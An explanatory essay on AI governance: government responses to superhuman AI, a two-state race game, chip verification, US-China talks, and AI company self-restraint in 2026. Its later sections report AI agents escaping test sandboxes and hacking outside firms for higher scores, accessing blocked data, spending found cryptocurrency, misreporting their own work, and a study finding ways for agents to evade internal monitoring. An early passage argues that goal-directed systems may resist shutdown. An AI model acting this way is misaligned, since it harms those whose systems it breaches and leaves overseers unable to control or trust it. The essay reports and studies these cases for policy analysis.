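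Sherman took comfort in the difference between intelligence and ambition, which he defined as the wish to survive and to change the world in order to survive. He gave the example that his pet mouse would mind being switched off, while his washing machine did not. Because evolution gives every animal some ambition, he worried at least as much about genetic engineers as about AI, since they might produce a 2,000-pound mammal with a 300-pound brain. He had urged DARPA to develop computers that were as useful as possible without being self-aware, or at least without being ambitious.

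The distinction is a good one, but it is less reassuring than he thought. Unlike a washing machine, a system that pursues a long-term goal may resist being switched off, even without a survival instinct, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. Companies also want AI that can carry out long projects by itself, so commercial pressure favours something very like ambition.

Sherman's best argument was that society would have far longer to prepare for AI than the six years between Einstein's letter and the first atomic explosion, "unless we choose to squander the next few decades". The peaceful uses of nuclear technology came after the bomb, but he expected AI to bring large and undeniable benefits for decades before the serious dangers appeared. He feared that society would waste this time, since people tend to ignore a problem until it arrives. He wanted to develop useful computers without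 creating new levels of intelligence, and then to pause and decide whether to go further.

Sherman seems to have been right about the order of events, but he did not explain how a government would stop at the right point. Early benefits make pausing harder, because by the time the danger is clear, millions of people have jobs, investments and habits that depend on the technology.

Sherman also overstated his evidence when he told the conference that the expert witnesses of 2003 had agreed on roughly 25 years. Colvin had said 45, and Winner had declined to give a number. Anyone can check the transcript, so exaggerating it could make his colleagues less likely to take a strange danger seriously.

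### The White House report of October 2016

On 12 October 2016, thirteen years after the hearing, the White House published the US government's first broad policy report on AI, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. It had held public workshops and asked for comments beforehand. By then, neural networks had transformed speech and image recognition, and in March that year a Google DeepMind program had beaten one of the world's best Go players. Well-known figures such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had warned that AI could threaten humanity.

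The officials who wrote it discussed the intelligence explosion openly, which was an advance on 2003. They agreed with the view, common among experts in industry, that AI able to match people across the full range of mental tasks was at least decades away. They concluded that concerns about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. Their argument was roughly this:

1. Either the long-term fears are justified or they are not.
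2. In both cases, the government should now improve the security, privacy and safety of existing AI and pay for research on longer-term problems.
3. So it doesn't need to decide who is right before it acts.

This approach cleverly avoids a dispute that nobody could settle, and much of it is sound. Engineers who learn to make today's systems reliable may learn something about making stronger ones reliable. President Obama expressed the same priorities in an interview with *Wired*. He joked that somebody should stay close to the power cord, but said he had asked his security advisers to worry less about machines taking over the world than about hostile people breaking into computer systems.

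The second step is the weak point. Preparations that are worth making only if the long-term fears might be justified tend to be slow. Governments need years to train inspectors, agree on what counts as a dangerous ability, or negotiate a treaty that rivals can check. A government that expects superhuman AI in thirty years can leave such work for later, but if the AI might arrive twenty years sooner, it should start some of the work now.

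The officials recommended that the government follow AI's progress in other countries and that companies warn it when important milestones were near. But they did not decide which milestones would change the policy, or how. They published this advice less than four weeks before a presidential election, and the next administration had no duty to follow it.

Hibbard was pleased in May 2016 when the White House announced the initiative, because he had long considered AI's social and political dangers more serious than its technical ones. He sent in a comment asking for AI development to be transparent. In November, after reading the resulting report, he published a reply titled "White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI".

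Ten years later, AI still can't do everything that people can, so the forecast of "at least decades" has not quite failed. But it looks much too confident now that AI programs are settling famous mathematical problems.

### Britain, Europe and Japan

Other governments had similar priorities. In 2000 a British task force recommended new telescopes to look for dangerous asteroids. In 2003, amid newspaper stories about self-copying robots that could turn the world into "grey goo", the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine nanotechnology. The two academies reported the next year that such robots were too remote a prospect to need regulation, and that small particles deserved more caution. Colvin had given Congress much the same advice.

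On the day the White House report appeared, the House of Commons science committee published its own report on robotics and AI. The committee recommended a standing commission to study AI's ethical, legal and social effects, but considered general regulation premature.

In May 2016 Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg, drafted a resolution on the law of robotics that contained the strongest warning of the period. One of its opening paragraphs stated that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades, and that without preparation this could threaten humanity's ability to control its own destiny and ensure the survival of the species. The version that the parliament adopted in February 2017 reduced this warning to the possibility that AI would surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term. The practical proposals were mainly about liability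 for accidents, jobs and the registration of robots.

Japan's attitude had changed the most since the 1980s. In 2015 a study group at its communications ministry discussed the Singularity as something that might happen in the 2040s. At a meeting of G7 ministers in April 2016, Japan proposed common principles for AI developers, including that people should be able to control the systems. The principles were voluntary, and Japan still wanted its companies to catch up in AI.

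### Neglect or reasonable priorities

In the 1990s officials had good reasons to leave superhuman AI alone. Their own projects had fallen short, expert estimates of the computing power it would need differed by factors of millions, and nobody had proposed a rule that a government could enforce. An AI law passed in 1993 would probably have regulated the logic-based programs of the time and missed the neural networks that later mattered. Even Hibbard's carefully considered limit of 2003 was obsolete within twenty years.

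After 2003, Congress had less excuse for neglecting the danger, because it had heard the forecasts, written the subject into law and ordered a study. It had noticed the danger long before there was any visible sign of it, which many critics of government would have thought impossible. But it did so largely because one member kept asking about it, and it left the follow-up to a nanotechnology programme that had other work to do.

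A small office to track AI, with $10 million a year like the proposed asteroid telescopes, would have cost about 1% of what the Act authorised for nanotechnology. When a neural network won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, the office's staff could have told Congress that the field had changed. They could also have reported each year on how much computing power the largest projects used, so officials in 2016 would have had their own figures instead of relying on industry experts.

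Congress couldn't fund an office for each of the hundreds of speculative dangers, but legislatures have named very few of them in statutes, and fewer still could have permanent effects. Winner had offered the committee a sensible way to choose among them when he suggested judging technologies partly by whether people could reverse their effects. By that standard, superhuman AI ranked near the top even if it was unlikely.

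Governments' spending priorities were mostly reasonable, but they neglected to prepare to change them. Colvin was right in 2003 that the danger from toxic particles deserved more money than the danger from thinking machines, and Obama was probably right in 2016 that hackers were the more urgent problem. But neither Congress nor the White House decided what evidence would show that AI had become urgent, or gave anyone the job of looking for it.

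## Whether restraint would only hand the lead to a rival

A government that judged AI dangerous might still do nothing, for fear that another country would carry on. Vinge expected bans to fail even if every government were "in deadly fear" of superhuman machines, because whoever forbade an advance would only let someone else get it first. He also thought competition would undermine safety rules, because any rules strict enough to control a superhuman mind would make it less able, and people would prefer to build the more capable and more dangerous kind.

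Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute made a similar argument about molecular manufacturing, rather than AI, at the 2003 hearing where Sherman asked about superhuman intelligence. Molecular manufacturing would build large objects atom by atom. In her written testimony to the House Committee on Science, Peterson warned that law-abiding nations that delayed would "relinquish the lead to others". She wrote that for the United States and other democracies, failing to develop the technology "would amount to unilateral disarmament".

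Peterson also thought that delay would make the work harder to monitor. In 2003 a serious project would have been large enough to notice, but better tools would later let people do the same work out of sight. She proposed a fast, well-funded international project that everyone could see, alongside research on how to verify arms control. She cited estimates that it could succeed in ten to fifteen years. Nobody started such a project, and 23 years later no country has molecular manufacturing, so the delay has not put any country behind a rival.

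### A game with two states

A simple game can show when Vinge's claim holds. Two states each decide whether to race towards superhuman AI or hold back. The numbers below are illustrative, and only measure how much each state likes an outcome:

- If both hold back, each gets 10.
- If only one races, it gets 15 and its rival gets 4.
- If both race, each gets 8.

If either state races, there is also a probability p of a catastrophe that leaves both with 0. The table shows what a state can expect on average.

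| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10 | 4(1 − p) |
| **Race** | 15(1 − p) | 8(1 − p) |

If the rival races, racing is always better, because 8 is more than 4. If the rival holds back, racing is better only when 15(1 − p) is more than 10, so p must be below 1/3. When p is below 1/3, then, a state should race whatever its rival does, as Vinge and Peterson thought. Both states then race and each gets at most 8, although each would have had 10 if both had held back.

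When p is above 1/3, mutual restraint is stable, because a state that expects its rival to hold back does best by holding back too. But mutual racing is also stable, since a state that expects its rival to race still prefers to race. The result depends on how much each state trusts the other. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability c should hold back when c is greater than 4(1 − p)/(11p − 1).

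| Probability of catastrophe | Confidence in the rival needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 100% |
| 40% | 71% |
| 50% | 44% |
| 60% | 29% |
| 80% | 10% |

Fear can therefore help governments reach an agreement. If they were all in deadly fear of transhuman AI, as Vinge imagined, they would need relatively little trust in each other to stop developing it. They might still race if each felt sure that the others would, so verification is decisive because it gives each government a reason to believe that the others have stopped.

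Verification can help even when p is below 1/3. The basic game assumes that each state chooses once and cannot respond to the other. Suppose instead that inspectors catch a cheat early with probability d, and the other state then joins the race. Cheating is then worth (15 − 7d)(1 − p) on average. If p is 10%, cheating is worse than restraint once d is above about 56%. Even if there is no danger, cheating is worse once d is above about 71%.

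The results depend on several other assumptions:

- **Restraint is worth 10.** A government that expected to miss great medical advances might put it at 6. Racing would then be best until p reached 60%.
- **A second racer adds no danger.** If each racer ran its own separate risk, a state would do better to hold back above p = 1/2 even while its rival raced.
- **There are only two states.** If ten states had to hold back and each had an independent 95% chance of doing so, the chance that all ten would is about 60%.

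The two states may also disagree about p, and one government's fear is not enough to prevent a race. Suppose one state puts p at 10% and the other at 60%. The first races whatever the other does. The second then races too, although it believes the race will probably end in disaster, because it expects 3.2 from racing and only 1.6 from holding back.

The frightened state could try to convince its rival with evidence, or it could compensate the rival for holding back. Compensation worth 3.6 would raise the confident state's payoff from restraint to 13.6, just above the 13.5 it would get from racing alone. The frightened state would keep 6.4, which is more than the 6 it could expect from breaking the deal and racing alone. In practice, the compensation might be trade concessions or access to chips.

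### What past restraint shows

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised not to build the bomb, accepted inspections and kept the right to nuclear power. Iraq ran a secret programme that inspectors missed until after the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. These failures did not lead the other members to abandon the treaty.

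The treaty did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from racing each other, and they had tens of thousands of warheads by the 1980s. But they later accepted limits. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that the START treaties allowed invasive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep mistrust.

One useful similarity between AI and nuclear weapons is that the most advanced work needs scarce equipment from a few suppliers. But anyone who has a trained model's file can copy it, so inspectors can't count models the way they count missiles. Companies also expect AI, unlike nuclear warheads, to earn a great deal of money.

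The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the best evidence for Vinge's view. It banned a whole class of weapons but set up no inspections, so it gave neither side a way to find out whether the other was cheating. The Soviet Union helped to draft it, then secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the main Soviet programme, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

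Yet the Americans lost little by keeping their promise. President Nixon had given up biological weapons before the treaty existed, partly because the country had nuclear weapons and did not need biological ones. In the game's terms, racing alone was worth much less than 15. AI resembles biological weapons in that the same laboratory can do harmless or dangerous work. But many officials think a lead in AI could decide a war, so governments would be much more tempted to cheat on an AI treaty without inspections.

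Countries can show restraint without a global treaty, as they have with editing human embryos that will become children. Many countries forbid it, and most scientists oppose it for now. In 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Researchers around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. No government hurried to catch up, although Vinge's argument might lead one to expect it.

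This restraint was relatively easy because editing babies gives a country no quick economic or military advantage. As with AI, a small number of skilled people can do the work, so professional disapproval matters. He Jiankui's experiment may have harmed the children, but the rule stayed in place. A single violation of a ban on superhuman AI, however, might cause the disaster the ban was meant to prevent.

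States have held back from some technologies for decades when they expected little gain from cheating or a good chance of getting caught, so forbidding a technology does not always just ensure that others get it. States would expect a large gain from superhuman AI, so an agreement to forbid it would depend much more on catching cheats.

### The case for getting there first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought companies might build AI as capable as human experts by 2027 and that it would soon automate AI research. He compared the resulting military advantage to that of the American-led coalition in the Gulf War, which had better technology than the large Iraqi army and defeated it with few losses. If superhuman AI gave a similar advantage, a dictatorship that got it first might never lose power.

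He also argued that a longer lead makes people safer, because a country two years ahead has time to stop and fix a dangerous system, while a country two months ahead does not. So he wanted the United States to protect its AI secrets, build its computing centres at home or in allied countries, and eventually run AI development as a government project. Once it was clearly winning, it could offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits.

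Current American policy also emphasises winning, but it does not include his plan for a government project. In September 2026 President Trump called efforts to slow AI development part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that keeping the lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

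Aschenbrenner is right that a lead gives the leader time, but the leader has to be willing to use that time to slow down. A leader who fears losing the race has the same reason to hurry with a two-year lead as with a two-month one, unless a law or a treaty sets a stopping point. The lead may also be too short. WYSO reports that by some measures Chinese models are as capable as American ones. A few days before Trump's remark, US security agencies accused Chinese developers of "distilling" American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many companies use the method. If followers can copy the leader this easily, the leader gains less from racing alone than Aschenbrenner thought, and also loses less by stopping.

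A second problem is that the rival can also hear the argument. In September Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger and that the United States should keep restricting chip sales, but also that a global slowdown needed China's cooperation. The state-run *Global Times* called his essay "a 'Cold War playbook' for the AI sector". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety could look like if the United States also denied China chips. Every public promise to win gives the other side a reason to expect a race, which lowers c in the game.

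Winning the race also protects nobody from an uncontrollable machine, and in the game the catastrophe destroys the winner too. Aschenbrenner's case is most convincing to someone who thinks the wrong government is a larger danger than the machine.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, offers an alternative to trusting rivals or trying to beat them. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that no great power would let a rival build AI that could dominate it. It would sabotage the project, first with spies and cyberattacks and, if those failed, with strikes on data centres. Since each side knows this, both should be deterred from trying to build such AI. They called the situation mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear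 doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought it already existed.

In the game, sabotage makes racing alone less attractive. Suppose it works half the time and leaves the racer with 4 instead of 15. Racing alone is then worth 9.5 on average, even if there is no danger of catastrophe, so holding back is better, and neither state has to trust the other's promises.

But each state does have to know what the other is doing. In nuclear deterrence, a government retaliates after an attack that everyone can see. Here it would have to strike before any attack, based on a guess about how far a rival's research had got. It might miss a real breakthrough, or bomb a data centre that was training nothing unusual. A strike on a nuclear power's territory could also start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent.

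Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recognised some of this, and wanted states to agree on which projects would provoke sabotage, keep data centres away from cities, and consider mutual inspections. With those additions, their proposal needs many of the same inspections as a treaty. Barnett, who works at MIRI, also includes military force as a last resort for enforcing a treaty, but notes that leaders might be unwilling to commit to it.

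Wang has since become Meta's chief AI officer and now doubts that control would last. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he wrote in November 2026 that he could hardly imagine people staying in control of machines a thousand times more intelligent than they are. Sabotage can delay a rival, but it does not make a country's own machine safe.

### What inspectors can check

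Verification requires locating existing chips, tracking where new ones go, and monitoring what people do with them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviewed eight proposals for AI agreements to see which of these tasks would fail first as dangerous AI came to need fewer chips.

New chips are the easiest to track. One company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of those chips, and three firms make the fast memory they need. Inspectors could count chips as they left the factory, and in the worst case governments could halt production.

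Inside a known data centre, inspectors could use sealed cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes how to monitor a whole site at its link to the outside world, which would avoid checking every chip. Many of these tools are still prototypes, and Barnett warns that they would have to withstand attacks by a state. If neither side trusted the tools, each could switch off its chips and let the other's inspectors confirm it. That would be convincing, but it would also prevent anyone from using existing AI on those chips.

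Hidden sites are the hardest part. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the buildings for only 15% of them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

Satellites can find the larger sites by their cooling equipment. A building with 10,000 H100 chips covers only about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers that normally serve much larger buildings. In one test, a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The table also shows how long a site of each size would take to train a model with its chips running at 40% of full speed.

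| H100 chips | Power | What an outsider could notice | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large site, difficult to hide | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers, unless the owner conceals them | 2.9 days | 290 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Coolers like those on a hotel or hospital | 29 days | 7.9 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container | 290 days | 79 years |

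The chance of catching a secret run therefore depends heavily on the threshold. Inspectors would have a fair chance of catching a run of 10²⁶ operations, because it needs either a huge site or a long time. A thousand chips could finish a run of 10²⁴, the ceiling in MIRI's proposed ban, in a month, so inspectors could easily miss it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state deliberately concealed its work, nobody could rule out a hidden site of even 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

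The task also gets harder every year. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the upper end, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations now would need less than 2 × 10²⁴ a year from now. A lasting agreement would therefore have to restrict research as well. Inspectors could interview the few researchers who can advance the frontier, but this would help much less once AI did the research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores such methods and warns that it might also help people evade them.

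Inspectors would have to act before anyone trained a dangerous model, because training may take tens of thousands of chips but running the trained model takes only a few. The largest openly published models fit into about a terabyte, which an ordinary laptop can store, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a model has been deleted.

Export controls may provide a trial of verification. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) compares ways to check that chips stay where the buyer said they would. Physical inspections are well established but intrusive. In a newer method, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot make the chip seem closer than it is. Hibbard's chip locks and inspectors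 of 2003 have become real engineering projects, though China may be slow to trust tools that the United States developed to keep chips from it.

Koopmanschap and Barten did not study how the United States and China would check each other, or whether either would let foreigners into military data centres, though these questions matter most for the game. Current verification methods could probably support a limit on the largest training runs if both governments opened their sites, but not yet a strict ban that someone was determined to evade.

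### What Washington and Beijing want

Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed, during Trump's visit to China in May 2026, that their governments should hold talks on AI. At a summit in Washington in September, they added a channel for handling AI incidents and scheduled a meeting for November, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The American statement called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that Trump had coined that name for AI after posting that he disliked the word "AI". The name therefore does not mean that the talks are only about superhuman AI. Both governments said the talks were for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and neither mentioned limits.

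Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in all military decisions that use AI and not to let AI start a major military operation by itself. VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the meeting. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement. Like the Biological Weapons Convention, the agreement relies on each side's word, but it is much less precise than the convention.

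Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency as reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. China's government also wants a global framework for AI, and accuses the United States of using its advantages to hold other countries back. Trump said in Shenzhen that "we have to be careful" with AI, but he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of it.

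Meanwhile the competition has intensified. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries' data centres. Nvidia's H200 is the best chip China can buy with a licence, and Bessent said China was ordering few of them while it tried to develop its own. If China succeeds, inspectors will have to monitor a second supply chain.

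Each country is also gathering partners. The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial from Hong Kong, describes Pax Silica, an American-led group of 26 signatories that tries to secure the supply of chips and minerals. China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, launched in July, has 37 members. Some countries, such as Kazakhstan, belong to both. The groups could make an agreement easier if each power brought its partners along, or they could harden into rival blocs.

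In late 2026, both governments say they want AI under human control, but neither has offered to limit its own development in return for limits on the other's. The incident channel is still worth having. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, five years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An honest report of a dangerous accident might also do more than any speech to bring the two governments' estimates of p closer together.

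### What would settle the matter

Evidence could narrow most of this dispute. If Chinese companies keep matching American models within months, a lead is worth less than Aschenbrenner supposed. If AI systems cause serious accidents that their builders cannot explain, both governments may come to fear the race more than they fear each other. If the computation needed for dangerous AI falls sixtyfold a year, Vinge will have been right, though for a different reason than he gave, because inspectors will soon have nothing large enough to look for.

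The United States and China could test verification themselves. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists could not agree on how to measure underground nuclear explosions, so each team measured a test at the other's site. Two years later their governments ratified a 1974 treaty limiting such tests. The United States and China could each hide a thousand chips in their own territory, and then ten thousand, and let the other look for them under agreed rules. If inspectors kept failing to find the larger site, a government would have good reason to think that restraint would let a cheating rival take the lead. If they usually found it, fear of a secret rival would no longer be a good enough reason to race.

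## Whether AI companies restrain themselves without binding law

When the Extropians argued about bans in 1999, nobody had built anything dangerous enough to show how its builders would behave. By the end of 2026, the leading AI companies had stopped training runs, dropped a planned release and given outside testers access to their internal models. Their systems had also broken into other organisations' computers, and some of those organisations found out only months later.

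A company gives better evidence of restraint when it gives up something valuable before anybody gets hurt, with no law requiring it, than when it stops after a public embarrassment, which its lawyers would probably advise anyway. Acting before any harm is also much closer to what defenders of AI companies had hoped for.

### Pauses and a cancelled release

In July 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke out of a closed testing environment. Hundreds of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026). They were taking a cybersecurity test, and breaking in was a way to get a higher score. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they also hacked a second company, Modal Labs.

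OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then resumed smaller runs but held back a large one until 28 August, when new security requirements were in place. It also adapted the hardest tasks from the original test to tempt models into attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of these trials. The next model, GPT-6 Astra, never did, which is encouraging, though models have become better at recognising tests.

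The new security measures failed within a month. On 20 September a model in training reached a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into numbers, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. But the run did not stop automatically, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Somebody shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

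OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. In November it published new rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* summarises. Frontier training no longer has live internet access. A central system called Control Room can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds, whether or not the job complies. But the 35 seconds start when somebody gives the order, and in September people hesitated over whether to give one.

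The rules also call for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to run. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but it treats full safety cases as a future goal. The company accepts that they will slow its releases.

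OpenAI's leaders still decide whether the evidence is good enough, even though they would bear the cost of a delay. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommends safeguards and the leadership can approve or reject them, while a board committee oversees the process.

The best evidence of restraint is probably OpenAI's decision on 28 September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond the tasks that people had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

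No law required this decision, and the model had not caused a public scandal. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since customers don't want an assistant that lies about its work. The sacrifice was brief, because GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

Anthropic's record of pausing is shorter. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic was insisting its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that Anthropic later delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks and said no security incident had prompted the delay. If that is true, the delay is a better example of restraint than a pause after an escape. But outsiders can't easily tell a delay for safety from an ordinary change of schedule.

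### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can judge such claims only if they can see what happens inside the companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates dangerous AI abilities, ran a trial of this kind of access in February and March 2026. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning.

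In October Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff access much like an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced similar but more limited arrangements with METR and three other organisations, under which it can also ask them to delay publication.

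This access has revealed facts that the companies might not have disclosed themselves. Two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to evade it. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

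The comparison with bank examiners makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Anthropic invited METR, and no law obliges it to renew the invitation. An evaluator that wants to keep this access has some reason to soften its criticism, even if the company applies no pressure. The arrangement is still a real concession, and a legislature could copy it. The law would mainly need to remove the company's power to choose the examiners and end their visit.

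### Incidents that came out late

By 16 October OpenAI had published reports on 19 cases in which its models misbehaved. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) found that most happened in May or June and that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In one case, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had blocked its first request. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet online and spent money from it to finish a task, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

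In both cases the model's written reasoning included the question of whether the act was permitted, and the model then carried it out. In the hospital case, an automated grader also failed to flag the behaviour consistently. This failure may matter more than the download, because a model that is graded well for a break-in is more likely to attempt another. On 6 October a different grader tried to submit fraudulent reports.

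The best documented delay is in OpenAI's reporting of a breach to the Australian government. On 18 June, during an internal test, an OpenAI agent was looking up public spending on medicines. When the Medicare statistics portal denied it information, it found a way into the system behind the public site. It saw unpublished aggregate figures and file names but no personal records. An Associated Press report carried by WSVN, *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, says OpenAI told the government on 10 September, in an email to a department's generic address. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company had taken "way too long".

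ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI noticed the breach only in August and attributed the remaining delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Of the 84 days between the breach and the email, at least 44 passed before OpenAI knew, and between 10 and 40 passed after it knew. Australia's own security agencies also missed the intrusion. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal further delays in Canberra.

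Late detection is a technical failure that better monitoring can reduce, but a company can also choose not to disclose what it has detected. Reuters found that OpenAI officials knew its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and chose not to disclose it. According to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*, the company said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. OpenAI acknowledged some other cases, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after outsiders had reported them.

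Yudkowsky argued in 1999 that a ban would drive AI work into secrecy, where nobody outside could correct its mistakes. In 2026 there was no ban, but outsiders still learned of many mistakes late or by accident. Companies have commercial reasons for secrecy regardless of the law.

OpenAI has since tried to improve its disclosures, which it conceded had been ad hoc and less frequent than ideal, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Any employee can now flag an incident for publication, but technical staff decide whether to publish it. Martin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* that the company also said it did not believe the industry had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

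OpenAI has published more reports than most companies, which makes its record look worse but doesn't show that it is the most careless. Anthropic and Meta have reported similar escapes during internal tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). In cybersecurity tests, Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by the two leading companies' models. Most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and only two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If the public punishes whichever company discloses the most, it will get fewer disclosures.

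### What the employees say

Employees often know about problems before anyone else, so how a company treats those who raise them is good evidence of whether it restrains itself. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found they broke its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety.

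Korbak said that talking to METR was the job, and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

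Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. A company has to protect some secrets, even from friendly evaluators, and a safety researcher can break a reasonable rule. But OpenAI wrote the rule, investigated the breach and chose the punishment, and its remaining staff may now be less open with evaluators.

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others thought training should stop. OpenAI replied that its new requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal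 does not make it safe.

"Many" is imprecise, and employees who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. Still, the report is some evidence that AI companies restrain themselves, since both companies were apparently keeping their strongest models from customers. That is only partly reassuring, because a model can escape or help build its successor without being sold.

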